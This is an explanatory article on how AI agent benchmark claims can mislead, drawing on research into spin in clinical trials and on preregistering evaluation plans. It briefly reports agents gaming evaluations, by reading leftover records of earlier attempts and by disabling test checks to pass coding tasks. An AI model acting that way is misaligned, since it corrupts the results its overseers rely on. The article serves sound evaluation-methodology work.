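# Reporting standards for AI agent performance claims

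## What an agent performance claim says and where it can mislead

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Agents fix software bugs, search the web and answer customers. The companies and researchers who build them publish claims about how well they perform, nearly always in comparison with something such as a rival product, an earlier version or human staff. Buyers, regulators and other researchers rely on these claims but mostly can't repeat the tests behind them. A reporting standard lists what the publisher of a claim must disclose so that readers can judge it. Medical researchers have had one for clinical trials since 1996. Several groups have proposed standards for AI agents, because an accurate number can easily give a wrong impression.

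### A refund agent

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that handles refund requests for online shops. The agent is built on a language model, which by itself only turns text into more text and cannot open an order record or pay anybody. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the customer's message and the shop's policy, carries out its tool calls, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", limits how much of the earlier conversation it sees, and ends the run after, say, twenty steps. Many papers call this software a scaffold, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. Here, "agent" means the model and the harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likewise treats a test of an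 agent as measuring both.

The vendor builds a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to test its product. This one has 100 refund requests, each with a simulated customer and a copy of the shop's database. The shop's policy allows a refund in 70 cases and forbids it in the other 30, where the agent should decline. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The vendor uses a short program that inspects the database afterwards to check that the agent issued the right refund, or moved no money if none was due. The program sensibly ignores what the agent told the customer, since an agent can announce a refund it never issued.

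The metric is the quantity the vendor reports, such as the share of attempts that succeeded. The baseline is whatever the vendor compares the agent with. A validator is a person or organization the vendor cites as confirming the claim, such as a consultancy that looked over the test.

With these terms, a complete claim has the form "this system, in this harness, beats this baseline on this metric by this much, as judged by this validator, so this conclusion follows." Headlines seldom include more than two or three of those parts, and the missing ones can matter a lot. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) grew out of two published scores, around ten points apart, for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. After an afternoon with both reports, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still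 could not tell which one to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the maintainers of the official harness had meanwhile changed its version label.

### One set of runs, many headlines

The vendor runs each of the 100 requests three times. The agent succeeds all three times on 50 requests, twice on 15, once on another 15, and never on the remaining 20, for a total of 195 successes in 300 runs, or 65%. Each row of the table below changes one part of the claim, while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

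| Part changed | A strong headline | A weak headline |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Solves 80% of requests (at least one success in three tries) | Solves 50% of requests reliably (three successes in three tries) |
| Baseline | 20 points ahead of the shop's old scripted chatbot, which scores 45% | 25 points behind the shop's refund staff, who score 90% |
| Harness of the baseline | New model gains 7 points on last year's model, which scored 58% in last year's harness | New model gains 1 point on last year's model, which scores 64% in the new harness |
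| Size of the difference | Solves 44% more requests than the chatbot | Solves 20 more requests in every hundred than the chatbot |
| Grader | 65% correct (the refund itself was right) | 55% correct (the refund was right and the agent checked the customer's identity first) |
| Validator | Reviewers agreed with the grader on all 20 conversations that the vendor picked | Reviewers disagreed with the grader on 2 of 20 conversations drawn at random |
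| Conclusion | Ready to run the refund desk | Handles about two-thirds of test requests from one shop |

Every entry is true, but some are better choices than others, usually because of how people will use the agent. Anthropic recommends counting "at least one success" for tools where one success is enough, and "success every time" where customers expect consistent behaviour. A refund desk needs the second measure, because the customer asks once and nobody there knows which of three attempts would have been right. No shop could achieve the 80% success rate in practice.

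The effects of these choices also add up. Combining the metric and the baseline that favor the agent gives the headline "80%, against 45% for the chatbot", a lead of 35 points. But the agent had three tries at each request and the chatbot had one, and the extra tries account for 15 of those points. A hostile reviewer could make an equally lopsided comparison against the agent by setting its 50% for three successes in a row against the staff's 90% for single attempts.

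### Why agents leave more room for this than question-and-answer tests

In a multiple-choice test, the model answers each question with a letter, and a program compares the letter with a key. Testers can still change the wording of the questions or pick a convenient subset, but they can adjust little else. Agent tests are harder to set up and score, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025), because testers have to supply a working environment and tools, and the outcome may be a piece of code, a changed file or an altered database, for which no simple key exists.

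Task length alone affects an agent's score. If an agent needs twenty steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes about 67% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. A modest change to the harness, such as a clearer error message when a tool fails, can therefore change the final score substantially with the same model.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness changes scores in practice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of its examples, from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That gap is 9.5 points, while six leading models in the standardised harness spanned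 only 4.9 points. However, this is a position paper, and its examples were chosen to support its thesis. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a direct comparison with smaller gaps in pass rate, between 0 and 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from chance.

A difference between two agents' scores may be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment on the retail tasks of *τ*-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service similar to the refund example. Changing only the harness setting moved one model's score by as much as 4 tasks out of 15, but rerunning one configuration with nothing changed also moved its score, from 11 tasks to 13. A two-task gap between two agents, each run once, is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

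Whether the harness counts as a nuisance depends on what the claim is about, and Hardy and colleagues have put numbers on this. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a reliability coefficient,

reliability = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

where *S* is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked, and *N* is the variance from accidents of the test that could change their order. A value near 1 means the ranking would probably survive a repeat of the test under different conditions. For complete agents, each a fixed pairing of model and harness, the coefficient lay between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models it lay between 0.148 and 0.841. Some models happen to suit some harnesses, and for a shop buying the pair that fit is a genuine merit and belongs in *S*. For someone asking which model is better in general, the same fit belongs in *N*. Testing on more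 tasks hardly helps, because extra tasks average out luck with tasks and do nothing about luck with harnesses: even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10. So "our agent came first on this benchmark" can be a solid claim while "our model is the best for agents", drawn from the same table of scores, is a shaky one.

The publisher of a claim can also get a higher success rate, at a higher cost, by using a harness that lets the model try again after a failure, or one that runs many attempts and keeps the one that looks best. Vats and Golev found that harnesses with similar pass rates differed by up to 40 times in the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) they used per solved task. A headline that gives only the success rate leaves out this difference.

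Information from earlier attempts can also leak into later ones. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of earlier attempts, which the testers had left in the environment.

Agents are often graded by software that has bugs of its own. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because both changes came before the new score, the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

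Errors can also favour the agent. Some airline tasks in *τ*-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules say cannot be changed, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the database alone. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The refund benchmark has the same weakness. A program that ignores every customer scores 30%, so a score of 65% looks more impressive than it is if the vendor omits that figure. Capable agents can also look for such gaps. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agents that passed coding tests by disabling the checks.

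### Spin

Spin is reporting that gives a more favourable impression than the results support, whether or not anyone intends it. The idea comes from politics, and among researchers, those in biomedicine have done the most to classify spin and measure how common it is. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, describe spin as a way to distort science reporting "without actually lying". They add that it is almost impossible to tell whether a given case comes from poor understanding of methods, copying common practice, unconscious habit or a wish to mislead.

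An engineer at the refund company may report the best of three tries because her team has always done so, but her readers get the same wrong idea of the product as if she had meant to fool them. A standard based on what the report contains can apply to everyone without accusing the engineer of anything, while one that required proof of bad faith would almost never apply.

Checking for false statements would not catch much either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve benchmark papers on how fully they described their own evaluations, and found many gaps but no paper that misstated what its authors had done. In this pilot, a single auditor read the papers but did not repeat any of the experiments, so it cannot show that the results were sound. It does suggest that papers omit details more often than they misstate them.

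### Reporting well and testing well

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a report must state, not of how to run the study. The best-known example is CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. Several correspond closely to the parts of an agent claim: what the comparison group received, which outcomes the researchers named in advance, who funded the trial, and what harms occurred. Hopewell and colleagues state that the list makes no recommendations for designing, conducting or analysing a trial, and that it should not be used to grade a trial's quality.

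A standard of conduct tells people how to test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, released for comment in January 2026, falls largely into this category. It covers how to define an evaluation's objectives, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results.

The refund vendor could follow a reporting guideline completely and still have weak evidence for its claim. It could disclose that the baseline was an old chatbot, that the agent had three tries to the chatbot's one, that the grading did not cover identity checks, and that the vendor chose the conversations for the reviewers. A careful reader would see that the comparison is weak and discount it, but would still not know how the agent compares with a good rival on equal terms, because nobody ran that test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that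 a paper could earn full marks on their own scheme and still have used the wrong baseline.

In practice, the two kinds of standard influence each other. Hopewell and colleagues expect their checklist to help researchers plan better trials by drawing attention to the issues, and it seems reasonable to hope that a vendor who has to name its baseline in public will choose a more defensible one. But Boutron and Ravaud note that some authors claim to follow a reporting guideline when their papers fall well short of it, so citing a guideline can itself be a form of spin.

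### Capability claims and safety claims

Most of the examples so far are capability claims, which concern what an agent can do. A safety claim concerns what an agent will not do, or will do only rarely, and some of the incentives reverse. Someone selling a capability wants the agent to perform as well as possible, while someone arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous is more likely to get the result they want if the test makes little effort to draw out its abilities. That effort can change the score a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little such effort and 62.2% with much more.

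A success rate also counts every failure equally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes using a language model to check full records of *τ*-bench conversations against rules set in advance. It reports that wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violations across all the models examined, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed. The refund agent failed in 105 of its 300 runs, so its success rate is 65%. That rate would be the same whether the agent handed all 105 customers over to staff, which would lose the shop some time, or sent some of them money that belonged to other people.

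## What research on clinical trials found about spin

Researchers can count spin in clinical trials because a trial's main conclusion normally rests on a primary outcome, a single result named before the study starts. If a new drug does no better than a placebo on that outcome and the authors recommend it anyway, a careful reader can identify the mismatch. Since 2010, several teams have searched trial reports for such mismatches, and a few have run experiments on readers of the reports.

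### Four types of spin

Boutron and Ravaud divide spin into misreported methods, misreported results, misinterpretation, and a remaining category that is mostly rhetoric. They note that other classifications are possible and that a single paper often contains several types.

Authors misreport their methods when they describe a study as more rigorous than it was. A survey of researchers who had published 2,235 trials described as randomised in Chinese medical journals found that only about 7% of the trials met the criteria for randomisation. An AI company does something similar if it calls its test tasks "unseen" after its engineers have tuned the harness on them.

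Accurate results can still be reported in a misleading way. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its makers can say that it halves the risk or that it prevents one stroke per 1,000 patients, and the first sounds far more impressive. Researchers can also leave results out, and comparisons of trial protocols with the published papers show that they favour outcomes that reached statistical significance. Similarly, a launch post for an AI agent might include charts for the five benchmarks on which the new model improved and omit the three on which it got worse.

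Researchers misinterpret results when they report sound numbers but draw conclusions that go beyond them. Boutron and Ravaud cite a study of support programmes for elderly people that found a risk ratio of 0.95, a relative reduction in risk of only 5%. The researchers concluded that such programmes "can help elderly people to live safely and independently". Researchers can also explain away a bad result. In one trial, 9,961 patients who had received a stent took either a longer course of anti-clotting drugs or a placebo. More patients died on the longer course, and the investigators used an unplanned analysis to argue that the drugs were not the main reason. An AI vendor would misinterpret its results if its agent completed one more coding task in a hundred than the previous version and the vendor concluded that the agent could maintain a company's software alone.

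Rhetorical spin comes from the choice of words. The frequency of positive words in medical abstracts rose from 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. Authors also dismiss earlier work as inconsistent or flawed and then present their own as the first clear answer. Similarly, a launch post may call a product "the first agent ready for real work" without discussing its predecessors.

### How often trial reports contain spin

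Several later counts copy the method that Boutron, Dutton and colleagues used in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials* (2010). The team collected 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006. They kept the 72 whose trials compared separate groups of patients, clearly identified a primary outcome, and found no statistically significant difference on it. This means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced any difference that appeared.

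Two readers assessed each report using a form the team had already tested. They recorded spin wherever a report presented the treatment as beneficial despite the nonsignificant result, or drew attention away from that result. Authors can do this by focusing on favorable results from a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients, by treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, or by stressing the treatment's benefit without mentioning the primary outcome.

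*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) applied the same definitions to 93 heart and circulation trials from 2015 to 2017, all of which again had nonsignificant primary outcomes. The table gives the share of reports with spin in each part of the report.

| Part of the report | 72 trials, December 2006 | 93 cardiovascular trials, 2015–2017 |
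|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Results in the abstract | 38% | 41% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 58% | 48% |
| Results in the main text | 29% | 38% |
| Discussion in the main text | 43% | 38% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 50% | 54% |

The samples are small, so the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. In both samples, spin was more common in the abstracts' conclusions than in their results, and busy readers are likely to see the conclusions first.

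Spin was, however, less severe in Khan and colleagues' sample than in the 2006 trials. They call spin "high" when the conclusion doesn't acknowledge the failed primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and doesn't call for further trials. They found high spin in 5% of abstract conclusions. *“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) gives the figure for the 2006 trials as 33% and reports 22% in wound care. Reporting may have improved over the decade, but better editing could also explain the gap, because Khan and colleagues took their trials from six leading journals, while the 2006 sample came from the medical literature at large.

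These percentages describe only trials that had missed their main target, where researchers had the most reason to spin their results, and not medical research as a whole. They also depend on judgement. Khan and colleagues' two readers had good but imperfect agreement on the conclusions of abstracts, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

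The definition of spin matters even more. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%) of treatments for a blood cancer, most often because researchers called disappointing results "encouraging" or described a "trend". *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* used a checklist that also counted an abstract as spun if it didn't mention adverse events, and 90% of the abstracts didn't. Anyone counting spin in agent announcements will also have to decide whether to include omissions, and could get a low or a very high figure from the same documents depending on that decision.

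Vendors commonly claim that a cheaper agent is "as good as" a leading one. Noninferiority trials test a similar claim in medicine, that a treatment is not appreciably worse than the existing one. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* covers cancer trials that failed to show this, and reports spin in the conclusions of 63.5% of the abstracts. Suppose the refund agent scores 65% and a rival 67%, each on 300 runs. Even if every run were independent, those scores would be compatible with the rival being more than nine points better. To call the two equal, the vendor would have to state how large a gap it would still count as equal, and then rule out a larger one.

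### What spin does to readers

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) tested whether spin changes what experts believe. The researchers chose 30 published cancer trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and a spun conclusion in the abstract, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running or reviewing research, to read one abstract in either its original or its rewritten form. Each clinician rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

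Readers of the spun abstracts gave an average rating of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for the other readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The interval implies that individual ratings probably varied by around 2.8 points on either side of the average, making the effect about a quarter of the ordinary variation between readers. Both groups remained sceptical on average. Readers of the spun versions rated the trials as less rigorous, although they were keener to read the full paper. The experiment measured each reader's opinion of one abstract and did not test whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

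The effect was larger among patients. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, recruited 900 members of an online health community, mostly patients, and gave each of them one news story about a drug, with or without spin. The same 0-to-10 question produced these differences:

| Research behind the news story | Average with spin | Average without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
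|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in patients, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues suggest that spin influenced the clinicians less because they were used to interpreting research, and because abstracts contain less spin than news stories and more data to check it against. But the two experiments also differed in design. For the news trials, the team picked stories with a lot of spin, and the rewritten versions removed the spin but also added warnings. One warning was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cell cultures reach approval for patients. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing spin and how much from adding information. The volunteers were also self-selected, since the team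 had sent out more than 80,000 invitations to find them.

Buyers of AI agents probably range from people like the clinicians, such as a machine-learning engineer reading a technical report, to people like the patients, such as a shop owner reading a launch post. Even expertise offers limited protection. In one study that Boutron and Ravaud cite, peer reviewers failed to identify the spin in the abstract's conclusion in 76% of reports.

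### From the abstract to the news

Most people never see the abstract, so it matters whether journalists filter out spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) compared 70 press releases about randomised trials, including successful trials, with the papers they described. It found spin in the conclusions of 28 abstracts (40%). Press releases contained spin for 26 of those 28 papers, and for 7 of the 42 papers without spin in the abstract. After adjustment for other factors, a press release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did (95% interval 2.8 to 11.0).

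The team also found news coverage for 41 of the trials. When the abstract contained spin, both the press release and the news story repeated it in 16 of 17 cases. When the abstract had none, the press release added spin in only 3 of 24 cases, and the news story repeated it each time.

Assessors who read only the press releases judged the treatment beneficial in 55 of the 70 cases, compared with 38 for those who read the full papers. Spin wasn't assigned at random, so the study can't prove that spin in the abstract caused the later spin. The researchers may well have influenced the press releases directly, and small trials had more spin in their press releases. Still, the pattern suggests that few of the people who later wrote about the trials corrected what the researchers had written. Press officers' releases contained spin about as often as those from other writers.

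### Spin in studies of medical AI

Several teams have looked for spin in research on AI in medicine. The systems they covered, models that predict a patient's risk or read scans, are simpler than agents. But the papers they reviewed often contain the same kind of claim people make about agents, that a new system beats an older method or a group of people.

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, reviewed 62 papers that presented machine-learning models for predicting the course or risk of cancer. There was no established scheme for classifying spin in such papers, so they adapted the medical ones and described what they found as "highly suggestive" of spin. None of the papers came with a protocol. In 15 of them, or 24%, the results did not match the analyses described in the methods section (the review's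 abstract gives 27%). Thirty-five papers used words such as "superior" or "accurate" without the evidence to support them.

The comparisons were especially weak. In 32 papers, researchers compared their model with models other teams had published earlier, and in 19 of those papers they declared their own model better. Only one of the 32 tested an earlier model alongside the new one. The rest used the figures in the older paper, which came from different patients. AI companies do much the same when they compare their own score with a rival's published score from a different harness. Some researchers also compared a flexible machine-learning model with a very plain version of an older statistical method, although they could have made the older method more flexible too.

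When authors compared models they had built, they usually relied on discrimination, which measures how well a model ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones. Only 4 of 32 papers also reported calibration, which measures whether predicted risks match what happens. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, adding ten percentage points to every patient's predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged but makes well-calibrated predictions too high.

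*Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) covered 152 machine-learning prediction papers from all areas of medicine. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the paper's model for daily practice, but 20 of those 21 models lacked external validation, a test on patients from outside the data used to build the model. An agent vendor does the same when it tests its product on its own set of 100 refund requests and declares it ready for any shop.

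Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed studies that compared AI systems with expert clinicians at reading medical images. They found few randomised trials and few studies that followed new patients forward in time. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), most of the non-randomised studies had a high risk of bias, and the groups of human experts were often small. Medical Xpress' *Concerns over 'exaggerated' study claims of AI outperforming doctors* (2020) reports Nagendran and colleagues' warning that overpromising language leaves such studies open to misinterpretation by the media and the public. However, their evidence is mostly about weak study designs rather than spin, since a weak study can still be described frankly.

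### How far the comparison with trials holds

A model launch usually has no primary outcome. The company publishes a dozen benchmark scores without saying which was meant to be the main test, so the 2010 method of counting spin can't be used. The closest medical parallel is in wound care, where Lockyer and colleagues found that a third of the trial reports specified no primary outcome. Of the 43 such reports they examined, 32 included at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract. A reader can check an AI company's claims in a similar way by comparing the headline with the full set of scores in the technical report, though this will miss any test that the company ran and never published.

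Trials also have public registries, where researchers record their plans in advance. Agent evaluations mostly have nothing similar. A registry makes some spin easier to detect but may not prevent much of it. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports that, among acupuncture trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, the abstract's conclusion contained spin in 13 of the 27 registered in advance and 17 of the 26 never registered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

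Drugs also change less than AI agents do. The tablet in a trial from 2006 is usually the same tablet today, so later trials can correct an inflated claim about it. An AI company may replace the model behind a product, or change the harness, before anyone has repeated the first test. But repeating an agent test costs less than repeating a drug trial, because nobody has to recruit patients. A competitor could rerun the 100 refund requests in a day if the vendor released the tasks and the harness and kept the old version available. With that access, others could correct an inflated claim about an agent much sooner than one about a drug.

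The four types of spin apply well to claims about AI agents, because they concern the relation between a study and what its authors write about it, and reviewers found most of them in machine-learning papers that had neither protocols nor primary outcomes. The frequencies can't be carried over in the same way, so spin in half of a set of failed heart trials does not mean that half of all agent announcements contain it. It would also be a mistake to look for spin only in companies' announcements, since Khan and colleagues found no significant link between spin and industry funding, and academics who build agents want attention too.

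Spin probably spreads from the first document to the news in AI as it does in medicine, and the path may be shorter. An editor and some reviewers have read a medical abstract before a press officer sees it. An AI company can write its own announcement and publish it the same day, so fewer people can catch a misleading headline.

The medical experiments make it likely that spin pushes readers' beliefs in the favourable direction, but the 0.71-point estimate is for cancer clinicians reading abstracts. Researchers could easily copy the design for agents by rewriting thirty announcements without the spin and asking a few hundred buyers which products they would shortlist.

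## Fixing the plan before the evaluation and accounting for every run

A company that doesn't name a primary outcome in advance can choose its headline score after seeing the results, and readers can't tell how many scores it chose from. Agent developers can prevent this as clinical trial researchers do, by writing the plan first, leaving a dated copy where others can check it, and reporting any departures from it.

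### What to write down

The refund vendor's plan would fit on one page.

| Item | What the vendor writes before the first run | What it can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent resolves more refund requests than the shop's scripted chatbot | Switch to a weaker opponent |
| Primary outcome | Share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all runs | Report "at least one success in three" |
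| Task set | The 100 requests, frozen on 1 March | Drop requests the agent failed |
| Harness | Version 2.3, at most twenty steps | Raise the step limit after a poor result |
| Effort level | The setting that customers will get | Report the best of several settings |
| Number of runs | Three per request, all counted | Keep going until a good score turns up |
| Exclusions | A run is void only if the test server fails; the vendor repeats it and reports how often this happened | Write off bad runs as glitches |
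| Analysis | Difference in success rate with a 95% interval, compared request by request | Try several tests and keep the kindest |

Many recent models have an effort level, a setting that controls how much they reason before they act and can greatly affect their scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model in the same harness scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games.

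Rules for excluding runs are easy to forget until something breaks, but a rule written in advance applies whether a run goes unusually well or badly. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports tests of Leni, a business-analysis agent, by the company that makes it. Server downtime disrupted one full run on 400 spreadsheet tasks, which scored 356. The company repeated the run and used the new score, 365, as its result, though the paper discloses both runs. Ten tasks changed from fail to pass and only one from pass to fail, which is consistent with downtime having lowered the first score. But a company whose first run had gone unusually well would have had little reason to look for server faults.

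### PREP-Eval as a template

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a fuller version of such a plan, with six phases and a checklist for each step. In the first phase, evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, who will use the result and what would count as success. In the second, they choose and justify their methods and analysis, and the checklist includes a warning against choosing a benchmark merely because it is popular. The third phase produces a project plan, and at step 3.2 the evaluators deposit everything written so far in a repository that records the date.

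They collect data only after that (phase 4), usually following a small pilot, and then analyse it (phase 5). In phase 6 they draw conclusions, review how the evaluation went, and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan (step 6.4). Carro and colleagues call the filings at steps 3.2 and 6.4 the desirable minimum. The first filing can be public, or it can be private and shared with a trusted outsider so that a company doesn't have to reveal an unreleased product to its competitors.

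One of their worked examples is similar to the refund agent. Students at Tsinghua University had built CHOPS, a customer-service agent, and tested it on questions from a physics-education platform. Carro and colleagues reconstructed the first three phases from the published paper. The plan lists three metrics: accuracy on instructions, accuracy on questions answered from guide files, and the number of characters read and written per question, as a measure of cost. It also lists the competing designs. Under the plan, GPT-4 and people will check the answers. It lists as a risk that data from such a specialised platform may not represent customer service elsewhere.

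The reconstructed plan is tidy, but it still leaves room for choice. Its metrics are meant to show whether CHOPS outperforms the other designs, yet it sets no margin by which CHOPS has to win. If CHOPS had been more accurate on instructions and less accurate on guide files, the students could have called either result the important one. The refund vendor's plan needs a sentence such as "we will call the agent better if the whole 95% interval for its lead is above zero".

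The examples based on real studies are all reconstructions, so they show that the format fits many kinds of evaluation but can't show that it changes what people report. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations. They also say that the protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, which is a problem because companies often finish their tests just before a launch.

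Cheating would also be easier than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of people, while a vendor can test an agent overnight and register the plan the next morning if the result is good. Carro and colleagues expect public registration to discourage this. If someone reviews the plan, they may ask for changes that can't be made once the evaluation is finished.

### Switched outcomes in medical journals

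Somebody also has to compare the plan with the final report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked up the outcomes that researchers had named before each trial began, using the protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not, and then searched the paper for each one. This took between one and seven hours per trial. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

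The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, which asks authors to disclose such changes. The team wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

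The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also accused the project of demanding an exact match in wording, which Goldacre and colleagues deny. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it lacked the space to print every outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of new outcomes in the papers.

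In a companion paper on the researchers' replies, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe one team's complaint that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome. The team had given patients the same questionnaires at several points over two years. Counting this way does inflate the total, and that trial alone contributed 21 undeclared outcomes. But the rule matters because a treatment may look good at three months and useless at twelve, and researchers who have not fixed the time point in advance can pick whichever suits them.

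A bigger limitation is that COMPare did not establish how many of the changes made a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies checked whether switching favoured statistically significant results, and found that it did in half the trials.

The project did have some effect. Lewis reports in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that *Annals* afterwards began requiring authors to publish their original protocols and any changes to them. The lesson for agents is probably that a registered plan does little good if no one looks at it. Developers could make it much quicker to check results against the plan by reporting them in the same order.

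### Positive results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, asked whether results change when researchers have to commit to a plan in advance. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

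Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. Chance alone can produce many such findings. If a useless treatment is tested on twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a falsely significant benefit, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

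Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons don't account for it, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. They concede that ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and that the institute became much more involved in running the trials. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in their sample, so it can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000, and they say the study can't show causation.

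Comparisons that don't depend on dates give a mixed picture. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) had favourable findings, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But researchers who don't register may differ in other ways, and 35 trials is a small group. Among acupuncture trials, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found no such gap. Primary outcomes were significant in 58% of the trials registered in advance and 51% of the rest. Registration may well reduce the number of false successes, but these results give little reason to expect a fall from 57% to 8%.

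### What reporting the best of several runs adds

The case for a plan doesn't rest only on medicine, because some of the bias can be calculated. Suppose the vendor tries six configurations of its agent that are in fact equally good, each averaging 65% in the long run. Any single evaluation will land somewhat above or below that. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about two-thirds of them fall between 63% and 67%. The vendor tests all six and reports the highest. On average it overstates the agent by

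*c*(6) × 2 = 1.27 × 2 ≈ 2.5 points,

where *c*(*k*) is the average of the largest of *k* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

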